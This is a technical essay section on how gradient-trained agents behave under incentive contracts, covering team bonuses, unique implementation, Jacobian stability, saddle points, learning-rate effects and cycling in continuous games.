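Training on long tasks can take far longer than any of these figures suggest. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) analyses a task with a chain of states. From the third state on, the score of the best action keeps falling until the agent has made enough progress two states earlier in the chain. By the time training starts to favour the best action, its probability is lower than it was at the start, so learning it takes longer.

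### Two agents and a team bonus

In the third example, two agents each decide whether to work, at a cost of 0.12. Their project succeeds with probability 0.1 if neither works, 0.3 if one does and 0.9 if both do. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays each agent a bonus $b$ if it does. If the other agent works with probability $y$, an agent gains

$$b\,(0.2 + 0.4y) - 0.12$$

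by working rather than shirking. With $b = 0.3$ the gain is 0.06 if the other works and −0.06 if the other shirks, so "both work" and "both shirk" are both equilibria. Under gradient play, agents that start with equal probabilities of working must start above 0.5 to end up working. At other bonuses between 0.2 and 0.6 the threshold is $0.3/b - 0.5$.

Each agent's payoff in this game is linear in its own probability of working, and therefore concave. A principal who checked only the previous section's conditions for a single agent's payoff to be concave would not have detected the problem. The false resting point arises because each agent's incentive to work depends on what the other is doing.

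A temporarily higher bonus works here too. If both agents start at 0.1, a bonus slightly above 0.5 for each makes both probabilities rise, and once both exceed 0.7 the principal can cut the bonuses to 0.25. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) contains a related example with two learning agents and two equilibria. An outside authority raises one agent's tendency to explore until only one equilibrium remains, then lowers it to its original level. The system ends up at a different equilibrium from the one it started at, an effect known as hysteresis.

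Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, turn this into a policy. In their model, a population has settled on a wasteful technology because everyone else uses it. An authority taxes income from the wasteful and the better technology at the same rate, which makes payoffs matter less and agents experiment more. In their example, the wasteful technology's share falls gradually to 69 per cent as the tax rises, drops abruptly to 15 per cent just past the critical tax, and goes to zero after the authority removes the tax. They prove that some finite sequence of tax levels, beginning and ending at zero, moves the population to the better technology from any starting state.

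The method favours the better technology because the wasteful one costs more to use and is worth choosing only if over half the population uses it. Agents that choose at random are therefore already in the better technology's basin of attraction. By the same logic, heavy exploration would lead both agents in the two-agent team to work if each bonus is above 0.3, because the threshold is then below one half. If each bonus is below 0.3, it would lead both to shirk.

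There is some evidence that people behave similarly. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper studied teams stuck at low effort and found that higher rewards for coordinating improved coordination, but large increases worked no better than small ones. Once a group had reached high effort, cutting the rewards made little difference. In *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings*, Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011) subsidised two of six players and then withdrew the subsidy. Coordination lasted in most groups when payoffs were random, but declined when they were deterministic. The two-agent calculation uses only expected payoffs, so it does not explain this difference. Human hysteresis is therefore at best a loose guide to how trained programs behave.

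### Paying for a single equilibrium

The principal can pay enough to eliminate the "both shirk" equilibrium instead of relying on history. If it offers the first agent slightly more than 0.6, that agent does better by working even if the other shirks. The second agent then needs only slightly more than 0.2, because its partner works. The total is just over 0.8, about twice the 0.4 that makes "both work" only one of the equilibria.

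Economists call this goal unique implementation. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2003; final version 2004) showed that the cheapest way to achieve it may be to pay identical agents differently. In the construction described in Winter's lecture slides of the same title (2024), the principal pays one agent enough to make working worthwhile even if nobody else works, the next enough if one other works, and so on. With three tasks that each succeed half the time without effort, and an effort cost of 1, the bonuses are 8, 4 and 2. If the agents' costs differ by a thousandth of one per cent, the cheapest scheme is still almost exactly 8, 4 and 2, and the agent with the lowest cost gets the largest bonus. Paying every agent a different bonus is optimal exactly when each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before.

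Winter also notes that equal low bonuses would be enough if agents could change their behaviour jointly. In the two-agent example, bonuses of about 0.2 each would then be enough, because two shirkers who agreed to start working would both gain, but agents cannot make such an agreement under gradient play.

Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested the idea on students in groups of three. Working cost 90 units of experimental money, and output was 20, 40, 65 or 100 units when none, one, two or three of them worked, respectively. Some groups received rewards of 3, 4 and 5 per unit of output, which makes "all work" the only equilibrium for players who care only about money. Others received 4 each, which makes "all shirk" an equilibrium too. Players worked 91.7 per cent of the time under unequal rewards and 72.2 per cent under equal ones, although the total reward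 per unit was the same. With only 23 groups, the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.065). If gradient agents in the equal-reward game all started with the same probability of working, it would have to be above about 22 per cent for them to end up working.

Trained agents may take a long time to reach an equilibrium even when it is unique. Suppose the bonuses are 0.65 and 0.25 and both agents start with a 10 per cent chance of working. The second agent gains from working only when the first works more than 70 per cent of the time, so at first it moves towards shirking. If the agents adjust their probabilities directly, the second agent's probability falls to zero almost at once and stays there until the first agent's passes 70 per cent. Both are working fully after about 100 units of time. If the agents have logistic policies, the second agent's chance of working falls for between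 470 and 980 units, reaching a low of 2.8 per cent, and then takes at least another 1,380 units to rise to 50 per cent. The unequal split still does better than paying each agent 0.45, which has the same total but leaves both shirking. With equal bonuses, each agent gains from working only when the other works more than 17 per cent of the time, and both start below that.

A later paper, *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020), lowers the total bonus by letting the principal make its offers privately and at random. In the two-agent example, suppose the principal picks one of the bonus pairs (0.6, 0.3), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2) with equal probability, adds a small amount to each bonus, and tells each agent only its own. An agent offered 0.6 works whatever its partner does. An agent offered 0.3 knows that its partner works with probability at least one half,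 which is just enough for it to work too. An agent offered 0.2 knows that its partner was offered 0.3 and will therefore work, so it also works. The average total is 0.67 instead of 0.8. With finer randomisation, the average total approaches 0.6 and both bonuses approach 0.3.

This scheme relies on agents' beliefs about each other's offers, and a gradient agent has no such beliefs. It could still carry over if the principal redrew the offers in every round of training and each program conditioned its behaviour on its own offer. Each policy would then learn to work at high offers first and at lower offers later. A program that received 0.3 in every round would again face the game with two equilibria. Halac and colleagues also point out that the scheme loses its advantage if agents can credibly show each other their contracts.

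In Hatakeyama (2025), *Incentives and discrimination*, the principal redesigns the work instead. In his example, two consultants must produce an analysis and a report. If each takes one task, neither's effort has any value without the other's. If each does half of both tasks, each adds 50 percentage points to the chance of success whatever the other does, and the optimal bonuses are equal. In the two-agent example, a reorganisation that made each worker add 0.4 to the chance of success would make working the better choice for both at any bonus above 0.3. For trained agents, this looks like the best of these options because neither agent has to wait for the other to learn.

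Private knowledge can also lower what the principal has to pay. In *Pay to Quit*, Park and Sohn (2026) consider specialists who know whether their part of a project needs repair. The principal offers a larger success bonus for opting out than for taking part. Specialists with nothing to fix opt out, and so do those who would otherwise take part and shirk. Participation therefore signals real work, and smaller bonuses are enough. The argument assumes that agents discard dominated options and expect each other to do so. Gradient agents would have to learn this by trial, one stage at a time.

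### Making the intended action dominant

An action is dominant if it is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. If each agent chooses between two actions and the intended one is dominant by a fixed margin, there are no false basins, because at every joint state an agent's expected payoff rises with its probability of taking the intended action.

If the principal can observe individual actions, making the intended action dominant may cost very little. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) illustrate this in *Get It in Writing* with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Defecting is therefore better by 1 whatever the other player does. If a contract requires a lone defector to pay the cooperator 1.5, both end up with −1.5. Cooperating then gives −1 instead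 of −1.5 against a cooperator and −1.5 instead of −2 against a defector, so it is better by 0.5 in both cases.

Any fine above 1 would work, and the amount above 1 is the margin. The players pay fines only to each other, and pay none once both cooperate, so the contract costs an outside principal nothing. In the previous example, the principal could see only whether the project had succeeded, so the team bonuses cost it an expected 0.72 per period.

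The low price requires that the defector be able to pay, which limited liability may rule out, and that the contract identify who defected. For longer games, Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts of this kind make every equilibrium without empty threats jointly optimal, provided the set of available contracts is rich enough. A much simpler set is enough if the next state of the world always reveals who deviated. The player that proposes the contract takes the whole gain, leaving the others no better off than without it.

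Training can start slowly even when cooperation is the dominant strategy. If cooperating has an advantage of 0.5, a player with a logistic policy that initially cooperates one time in a thousand needs about 2,000 units of time to reach cooperating half the time.

In Christoffersen and colleagues' scheme, signing is also voluntary, and any player can veto the contract. Suppose both players already know how to behave with and without the contract, so that having it in force is worth 1 to each. A player's signature has an effect only if the other signs too, so its incentive to sign is proportional to the other's probability of signing. If both start with a 1 per cent probability of signing, they take over 5,000 units of time to reach 50 per cent. A player whose own signature was enough would take about 108. A principal that can impose the contract avoids this wait. It would take experiments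 to find out whether trained agents learn to sign in practice.

When the agent chooses from a continuum, training can miss even a dominant choice. In the first example, with a bonus of 1, effort 0.82 is the agent's best choice, and it is dominant because there are no other agents. An agent that starts at 0.10 still slides to zero. The principal needs the slope of the agent's payoff to point towards the intended effort from every starting point. If it can observe effort, it can pay 1 per unit of effort up to 0.75 and nothing for effort beyond that. The slope is then 0.1 below the target and −0.9 above it, so an agent that starts at zero reaches the target after 7.5 units of time. The principal pays 0.75, compared with an expected 0.675 for the same effort under the success bonus. In the standard model, however, the principal cannot observe effort, so it cannot use this contract.

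## Stability theory: which resting points attract several agents

A single agent that takes small uphill steps never lowers its own payoff. With two agents, this is no longer guaranteed, because each agent's steps also change the other's payoff. Both payoffs can fall even when each agent's step would have raised its own payoff if the other had stayed put. In general, the agents are not jointly climbing any single function, so finding where they come to rest requires studying their joint motion directly.

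### The slope vector and its Jacobian

Collect every agent's own slope in one vector,

$$v(x) = \left(\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial u_n}{\partial x_n}\right).$$

With small steps of equal size, gradient play follows $dx/dt = v(x)$, and it stops where $v(x)=0$. Whether such a point attracts depends on how the slopes change around it. The Jacobian records this. For two agents with one number each, it is

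$$J = \begin{pmatrix} \dfrac{\partial^2 u_1}{\partial x_1^2} & \dfrac{\partial^2 u_1}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial^2 u_2}{\partial x_2 \partial x_1} & \dfrac{\partial^2 u_2}{\partial x_2^2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each diagonal entry is the curvature of one agent's payoff in its own choice. Each off-diagonal entry measures how much a change in one agent's choice changes the other's incentive.

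A small displacement $\delta$ from the stationary point changes at the rate $J\delta$. Along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, it grows or shrinks like $e^{\lambda t}$, and if $\lambda$ is complex, the agents also circle the point. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, all small displacements shrink to zero and the point attracts. If some real parts are negative and others positive, the point is a saddle, which the agents approach along some directions and leave along others. If all are positive, the point repels. For a two-by-two Jacobian, the point attracts if the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is negative and the determinant is positive.

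Here, a strict local Nash equilibrium is a stationary point at which each agent's payoff curves downwards in its own choice. This condition depends only on the diagonal of $J$, whereas attraction depends on the whole matrix, so a point can have either property without the other. But the eigenvalues of $J$ add up to its trace, which is negative at a strict equilibrium, so they cannot all have positive real parts. Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that, apart from borderline cases, a strict equilibrium is either attracting or a saddle.

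### An attractor that is not an equilibrium

The same paper constructs two-agent games whose only stationary point attracts although it is not a Nash equilibrium. One such game can be read as a contract. Before any payments, agent 1 has payoff $-1.5x_1^2$ and agent 2 has $0.5x_2^2$, and both choose numbers between −1 and 1. Left alone, agent 1 settles at zero and agent 2 runs to one end of its range. The principal wants both at zero. It makes agent 1 pay agent 2 the amount $t\,x_1x_2$, where a negative amount means that agent 2 pays. Then

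$$u_1 = -1.5x_1^2 - t\,x_1x_2, \qquad u_2 = 0.5x_2^2 + t\,x_1x_2, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & -t \\ t & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace is −2 and the determinant is $t^2-3$, so the origin attracts if $t^2 > 3$. But when $x_1=0$, agent 2's payoff is $0.5x_2^2$, so $x_2=0$ is its worst choice, and any move in either direction would raise its payoff.

The origin can attract both agents because agent 1 reacts to agent 2. Suppose agent 2 drifts to a small positive $x_2$. Agent 1 then gains by making $x_1$ negative, and heads for $-t\,x_2/3$. Once it gets there, agent 2's slope is $(1-t^2/3)\,x_2$, which is negative if $t^2>3$, so agent 2 moves back. With $t=2$, small steps bring the agents to the origin from every starting point in the square.

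Best responders never settle under this contract. Agent 2's best response is always at one end of its range, −1 or 1. With $t=2$, if agent 2 picks 1, agent 1 answers with −2/3. Agent 2 then switches to −1, agent 1 answers with 2/3, and agent 2 returns to 1, which restarts the cycle. No joint choice in the square is a Nash equilibrium.

The outcome also depends on the agents' relative learning speeds. If agent 2 learns $\tau$ times as fast as agent 1, the second row of $J$ is multiplied by $\tau$. The determinant stays positive, but the trace becomes $\tau-3$. When $\tau>3$, the trace is positive and the origin repels. Agent 1 then reacts too slowly to push agent 2 back, and the agents circle.

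Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, prove that this difference between equilibria and other attractors is general when two agents each control one number. A strict Nash equilibrium that attracts at one ratio of learning rates attracts at every ratio, while any attractor that is not an equilibrium becomes unstable at some ratio. Changing the rates multiplies the determinant by a positive number, so only the trace can change sign. At a strict equilibrium both diagonal entries are negative, so the trace stays negative at all rates. At any other attractor one entry is positive, and the trace becomes positive if that agent's rate is raised enough relative to the other's. A principal could therefore test whether an attractor is an equilibrium by speeding up each agent in turn and checking whether the point stays stable.

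Mazumdar and colleagues regard convergence to non-Nash attractors as undesirable. At such a point, at least one agent could gain by a small move of its own and fails to make it only because of how it learns. On this view, these attractors are artefacts of the learning algorithm rather than solutions to the game.

A principal need not agree, since it cares about what the agents do and not about whether they are satisfied. The contract above holds agent 2 at zero, which it could not do if the agents were best responders. But the arrangement fails if agent 2's developer raises the agent's learning rate, trains it to completion while agent 1 stands still, or switches to a method that compares distant actions, and contracts seldom control these things. A principal that can observe $x_2$ by itself can hold agent 2 at zero more reliably by charging it slightly more than $0.5x_2^2$. Agent 2's payoff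 then curves downwards, and the origin is a strict equilibrium that attracts the agents at every ratio of learning rates. Agent 2 pays nothing once it is at zero. The side payment therefore seems worth considering only if the principal can observe the product $x_1x_2$ but not the separate choices.

### A Nash equilibrium that training misses

For the opposite failure, give both agents the same payoff,

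$$u = -\left(0.5x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + 0.5x_2^2\right), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If one agent is at zero, the other's payoff is $-0.5x^2$, which is highest at zero. The origin is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even against large deviations, and each payoff is concave in the agent's own choice. But the eigenvalues of $J$ are −3 and 1, so the origin is a saddle. The sum $x_1+x_2$ shrinks like $e^{-3t}$, while the difference $x_1-x_2$ grows like $e^{t}$. Agents that start at 0.011 and 0.009 first approach the origin, then move away and reach the corner $(1,-1)$ after about 7 units of time, or 700 steps of size 0.01.

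That corner gives the agents a common payoff of 1 instead of 0, but it does not benefit the principal, who designed the contract to keep both agents at zero.

Small differences between the agents are enough to ruin the intended outcome here. Similarly, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, for every saddle of this kind, the set of starting points from which gradient play converges to it has zero volume. Their argument uses the stable manifold theorem, a standard result about motion near a stationary point. Close to a saddle, a displacement in any growing direction eventually carries the agents away. The points that stay close and converge therefore lie on a surface that has fewer dimensions than the whole space and so has zero volume. In the example above, this surface is the line $x_1=x_2$.

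That argument covers only starting points near the saddle, but the agents could also start far away and land on the surface later. To show that such starting points have zero volume, the proof runs training backwards. The agents may use different step sizes, provided each is below $1/L$, where $L$ bounds the size of the Jacobian everywhere. Each joint position then has exactly one predecessor and the backward step is smooth, so it maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. Going back one step, two steps and so on gives a countable collection of these sets, and their union also has zero volume.

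Agents that start at a random point therefore avoid converging to a saddle with probability one, even if that point is drawn from a tiny ball around the saddle. The result also holds when agents have only unbiased, noisy estimates of their slopes, as long as the noise has some component in every direction and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. It doesn't determine how long the agents stay near the saddle. In the common-payoff example, starting ten times closer to the line $x_1=x_2$ delays their departure by only 2.3 units of time, but the delay would be longer if the positive eigenvalue were smaller.

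The team bonus of the previous section also creates a saddle. With a bonus of 0.3, there is a third equilibrium, in which each agent works with probability one half, and the eigenvalues there are 0.12 and −0.12. If the agents adjust their probabilities directly, they approach this equilibrium only if their starting probabilities add up to exactly 1. These starting points form the line that separates the basins of "both work" and "both shirk". So even if no run ever reaches a saddle, the surface leading into it may determine which attractor the agents reach.

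### How common missed equilibria are

Mazumdar and colleagues looked for missed equilibria in linear-quadratic games, a standard benchmark for multi-agent learning. Two agents steer a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and their inputs. Each agent's loss is quadratic in the state and its own input. The state consists of two numbers, and each agent's input is a weighted sum of them, with weights that training adjusts.

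The researchers varied two weights in the second agent's losses. For each setting, they drew 1,000 random systems, with each of the four matrix entries uniform between 0 and 1. They computed a global Nash equilibrium by a method that does not rely on gradient play, then estimated the Jacobian there and checked its eigenvalues. They repeated the experiment ten times. Depending on the setting, up to about 25 per cent of the games had an equilibrium that was a saddle.

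*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that every stationary point in these games is a Nash equilibrium if the starting states vary in all directions, even though the payoffs are not concave. If the only equilibrium is a saddle, training therefore has no other point at which to rest. In two sampled games, the agents started within 0.25 of the equilibrium and ended up in a cycle. The positive eigenvalues in one of these games were only 0.21 and 0.06, so with a step size of 0.05 a small deviation took at least 66 steps to double. Someone who stopped such a run early could easily think it had converged.

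The lower end of the range is less clear. Both papers report frequencies from 0 to 25 per cent, but also at least 5 per cent at every value of the two loss weights. The later paper also reports no missed equilibria across a range of ways the second agent's input can enter the system, and that range includes one of the settings covered by the 5 per cent claim. The 25 per cent figure seems more reliable. It shows that the problem isn't just a rare exception in this family of games, but random matrices are a poor guide to how often it would affect carefully designed contracts.

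Making every stationary point an equilibrium is therefore not enough. *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (Chao, 2026) extends the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a payoff can be flat only at its maximum, to several agents. It shows that gradient methods reach an equilibrium in some of these games, and it proposes modified versions for cases where standard gradient descent fails. The common-payoff example illustrates why a condition on each agent's own slope cannot determine whether the agents converge.

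A change to the contract can make an unstable equilibrium attract the agents. In the example above, charging each agent $k\,x_i^2$ changes the eigenvalues from $-3$ and $1$ to $-3-2k$ and $1-2k$. When $k > 1/2$, both are negative, so the agents converge to the origin from every starting point, and once there they pay nothing. A principal that considered only best responses would see no reason for the charge, because the origin was already an equilibrium without it.

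### Side payments and shared bonuses

How a contract links the agents largely determines which of the two failures it risks. Suppose two agents affect each other only through a payment from one to the other. The payment adds to one payoff what it subtracts from the other, so the two off-diagonal entries of $J$ are equal in size and opposite in sign. Subtracting from each payoff a term that depends only on the other agent's choice would make the game zero-sum without changing the slope of either agent's payoff in its own choice, so results about zero-sum games apply. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that in two-agent zero-sum games every strict local Nash equilibrium attracts, but that other points can attract as well. The contract with $t\,x_1x_2$ is an example.

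Now suppose that the agents affect each other only through a bonus that both receive in full. Each agent's slope is then the slope of one common function, the bonus minus both agents' private costs. Economists call this function a potential and the game a potential game. Here $J$ is symmetric and gradient play climbs the potential. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that every attractor of a potential game, in the eigenvalue sense, is a local Nash equilibrium. From almost every start, if play converges, it converges to a local maximum of the potential. Training therefore misses equilibria that are not local maxima, which can exist because two agents moving together may be able to raise the potential when neither can do so alone.

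| How the agents affect each other | Does every strict equilibrium attract? | Is every attractor an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Only through a payment from one to the other | Yes | No |
| Only through a shared bonus | No | Yes |
| In any other way | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Unequal shares of a bonus do not change the second row. Dividing each agent's payoff by its share gives a potential game again, and restoring the shares only makes some agents move faster than others. So if the bonus is the only link between the agents, schemes that pay identical agents differently to obtain a single equilibrium cannot create a non-Nash attractor. Many real contracts will combine the two kinds of link, or add payments to agents who already affect each other. In those cases the principal has to compute the eigenvalues.

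### How fast each agent learns

Learning rates can change which attracting point the agents reach, even where they cannot change which points attract. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two agents that each choose a point on a circle. Each gets a higher payoff near its own preferred point and far from the other agent. This is a potential game with two attracting equilibria. If both agents start at an angle of $\pi/3$ and learn at the same rate, they reach the equilibrium with payoffs of about 0.97 and 1.70. If agent 2 learns ten times as fast, they reach the other equilibrium from the same start, with payoffs of about 0.32 and 1.29.

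The paper suggests that slower learners have an advantage, because a fast agent adapts to whatever the slow one is doing. In this run, though, the slower agent loses the most, so the advantage is at best a tendency. In another of the paper's simulations, four vehicles cross a circle while avoiding one another, and their relative learning rates determine which set of routes they settle on. The basin of attraction of the principal's intended equilibrium therefore depends on the agents' learning rates as well as on the contract.

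Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) prove in a second paper, *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, that strict equilibria of two-agent zero-sum games attract the agents at every ratio of learning rates, even when the agents have many parameters. In one zero-sum game with strong interaction, training was fastest when one agent learned about 28 times as fast as the other. In general games, the guarantee no longer holds once the agents have several parameters, so changing the rates can destabilise a genuine equilibrium.

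In a potential game, a strict local maximum of the potential attracts whatever the agents' learning rates, because small uphill steps still raise the potential. The same paper describes equilibria of potential games as not robust to learning rates in general, which is too pessimistic for equilibria that already attract. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that rescaling the updates in a potential game may change the basins of attraction but not whether an isolated equilibrium attracts.

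Outside potential games, rescaling the players' updates can change which equilibria attract them. Mahesh and colleagues study a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player has five parameters, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The game has two attracting equilibria that mirror each other, and in each, one player cooperates more and the other earns more. From 120 starting points, ordinary gradient play reached each equilibrium half the time. The researchers then multiplied each player's own gradient by a matrix that depends on both players' current parameters, without mixing the two gradients. The unwanted equilibrium became a saddle, and all 120 runs reached the other one. Neither equilibrium moved, because a zero gradient stays zero when rescaled.

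Many neural network optimisers also rescale updates, though not for this purpose. An intended equilibrium may therefore attract the same agents under the same contract with one optimiser but not with another.

### Changing the learning rule

If the principal also controls training, it can try to remove unwanted attractors by changing the learning rule. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, do this for two-agent zero-sum games. They trace the non-Nash attractors to the antisymmetric part of $J$, the part that makes the agents circle one another. Their method, local symplectic surgery, cancels it. In simplified form the agents follow

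$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \tfrac12\left(v + J^{\mathsf T}J^{-1}v\right).$$

Near a stationary point, this rule behaves as if the Jacobian were $\tfrac12(J+J^{\mathsf T})$. In a zero-sum game, the off-diagonal entries cancel and only the agents' own curvatures remain, so a point attracts the agents if and only if it is a strict local Nash equilibrium. Under the side-payment contract, the remaining matrix has diagonal entries −3 and 1, so agent 2 moves away from the origin.

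Three earlier modifications of gradient play, two of them meant to reduce circling, can still converge to non-Nash points. In a test game with three local equilibria and one other attractor, ordinary gradient play and several of its variants could reach any of the four, while the new rule reached only the equilibria. The new rule also trained a small generative adversarial network in about as many steps as ordinary gradient play. In this kind of system, one network produces images or other data and another tries to detect the fakes. The practical version of the rule avoids inverting a matrix, but each agent's update still depends on how its choice affects the other's slope. Independent developers may be unwilling to share that information.

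In potential games, the rule does not help agents reach the equilibria that gradient play misses. $J$ is symmetric in these games, so $J^{\mathsf T}J^{-1}$ is the identity and the agents follow ordinary gradient play. In the common-payoff example, they would still leave the origin.

Mahesh and colleagues go further and rescale the agents' updates to favour one equilibrium over another. In their version of the stag hunt, two hunters each choose how far to commit to a joint hunt that pays more than hunting hares alone. Gradient play reached the joint hunt from 36 of 81 starts and the hare equilibrium from the other 45, whereas with the designed rescaling all 81 runs reached the joint hunt. Because each hunter has only one parameter, rescaling the two updates separately could not have destabilised the hare equilibrium, for the same reason that learning rates cannot. The designed rule therefore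 mixes the hunters' slopes, so that each hunter's step depends partly on what the other would gain. It also requires knowing both equilibria in advance, and the experiments used exact slopes. A principal that only pays the agents could not apply such a rule, though a firm that trains them all itself might.

### Equilibria that withstand errors

A principal that cannot choose the learning rule can look for intended outcomes that attract the agents under many rules. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that a local equilibrium survives any sufficiently small change to the slopes of the agents' payoffs exactly when it is a corner of the set of possible choices and every available move from it lowers the mover's payoff at a strictly positive rate. An equilibrium in the interior of the set does not qualify, because the slopes there are zero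 and a small change to them shifts the point where they are zero.

The paper proves that these robust equilibria attract agents that start nearby, with high probability, under a broad family of learning rules. The family includes gradient ascent that keeps choices within their limits, and the result allows noisy gradients and a constant step size. Without the robustness margin, attraction can depend on the learning rule, as in one of the paper's examples, where a corner equilibrium attracts every run under one rule in the family and no run under another.

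Contracts can create such margins, as the fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma does. But the guarantee holds only when the agents start near the equilibrium. Unwanted equilibria can also be robust: under the team bonus of 0.3, "both work" and "both shirk" have the same margin, so they withstand small errors equally well.

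## Convergence theory: when gradient play settles and when it circles

The eigenvalue test describes motion only near a resting point, so a principal can't use it to predict whether agents that start farther away will ever reach it. They may instead circle an equilibrium forever, even if no agent's payoff has a suboptimal local maximum.

### A payment that makes two agents circle

Suppose agent 1 chooses $x$, agent 2 chooses $y$, and a contract makes agent 1 pay agent 2 the amount $xy$. If neither agent cares about anything else, then

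$$u_1 = -xy, \qquad u_2 = xy.$$

The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. Agent 1's slope is $-y$ and agent 2's is $x$, so under continuous gradient play the point $(x,y)$ always moves at right angles to its position vector and circles the origin at a constant distance. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian are $\pm i$, and because their real parts are zero, the eigenvalue test is inconclusive.

With discrete steps, the agents spiral outward, because each step follows the tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the origin by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so 100 steps of size 0.1 multiply it by about 1.64. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. For example, 1,000 steps of size 0.01 have the same total length and increase the distance by 5 per cent. Taking turns helps a little more, though the agents still circle. Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020)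 point out in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* that alternating steps stay bounded in games of this kind, where simultaneous steps may diverge.

The principal can stop the circling with a curvature payment. If it charges each agent 0.05 times the square of its own choice, the slopes become $-y-0.1x$ and $x-0.1y$, which adds a pull towards the origin. After 100 steps of size 0.1 the distance has shrunk to about 0.61 of its initial value. With a charge of $k$ per squared unit, the distance shrinks only if

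$$\eta < \frac{4k}{1+4k^2}.$$

For $k=0.05$ the limit is 0.198. If the payment between the agents is $b\,xy$ instead of $xy$, the 1 in the denominator becomes $b^2$, so a stronger link between the agents requires smaller steps or a larger charge.

The charge leaves the equilibrium alone in this game because both agents choose zero there. In less symmetric games it moves the equilibrium. Suppose the payment is $(x-1)(y-2)$, so that the uncharged equilibrium is $(1,2)$:

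| Charge per squared unit | Steps must be below | Distance after 100 steps of 0.1 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no step works | × 1.64 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | × 1.35 | (1.04, 1.98) |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | × 0.61 | (1.19, 1.88) |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | × 0.01 | (1.60, 1.20) |

If the principal knows the intended point, it can avoid the displacement by charging for the squared distance from that point. Otherwise, it has to trade accuracy against speed. In both cases, it must be able to observe each agent's choice.

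A different learning rule can make play settle without a charge, but the agents' developers have to adopt it. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, mentions the extragradient method, in which each agent takes a trial step, measures the slope of its payoff there, and uses that slope to step from its original position. In the $xy$ game with steps of 0.1, this produces exactly the same path as the charge of 0.05, and it does not move the equilibrium in the less symmetric version.

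### Cycles that attract

The circles in the $xy$ game are fragile, since the slightest charge breaks them if steps are small enough. Other games have cycles that pull agents in. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, study a zero-sum game that amounts to the payoffs

$$u_1 = \tfrac{x^2}{2}-\tfrac{x^4}{12}-\alpha xy, \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{y^2}{2}-\tfrac{y^4}{12}+\alpha xy.$$

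The payment between the agents has size $\alpha$. Without the payment, each agent's payoff has a valley at zero and peaks at $\pm\sqrt3$, and each agent settles at one of the peaks. For $\alpha \ge 1$, Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien prove that gradient play has a single cycle, which lies between distances $\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt6$ from the origin, and that the agents approach it from every starting point except the origin.

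Their argument works whenever the origin is the only resting point, which a short calculation shows is true once $\alpha$ exceeds $1/(2\sqrt2)$, or about 0.354. Below that value the game has four attracting resting points, one for each combination of signs. Two agents that would settle under a payment of $0.3xy$ therefore never settle under $0.4xy$. A curvature payment can also stop this cycle, but it must be at least 0.5 per squared unit because it first has to remove the valley in each agent's payoff.

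Adding noise does not necessarily end the cycling. In a second version of the game, a large population of copies represents each agent, and every copy follows its slope against the other population while receiving random shocks. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien prove that with a large enough $\alpha$ and small enough shocks, populations that start near the cycle keep circling forever. Researchers had hoped the shocks would end the cycling because the game has a unique noisy equilibrium, and the populations can converge only to that equilibrium.

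### Strong monotonicity

The safest contracts make the whole game strongly monotone. Write $x$ and $x'$ for any two joint choices and $v$ for the vector of the agents' slopes. The condition is that, for some $m>0$,

$$\bigl(v(x)-v(x')\bigr)\cdot(x-x') \le -m\,\|x-x'\|^2.$$

For a single agent, this condition means that the slope falls at a rate of at least $m$ as the choice increases, which is a strong form of concavity. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, used a slightly weaker condition, without the margin $m$. He proved that a game meeting this weaker condition has exactly one equilibrium and that a gradient-type process reaches it from every starting point.

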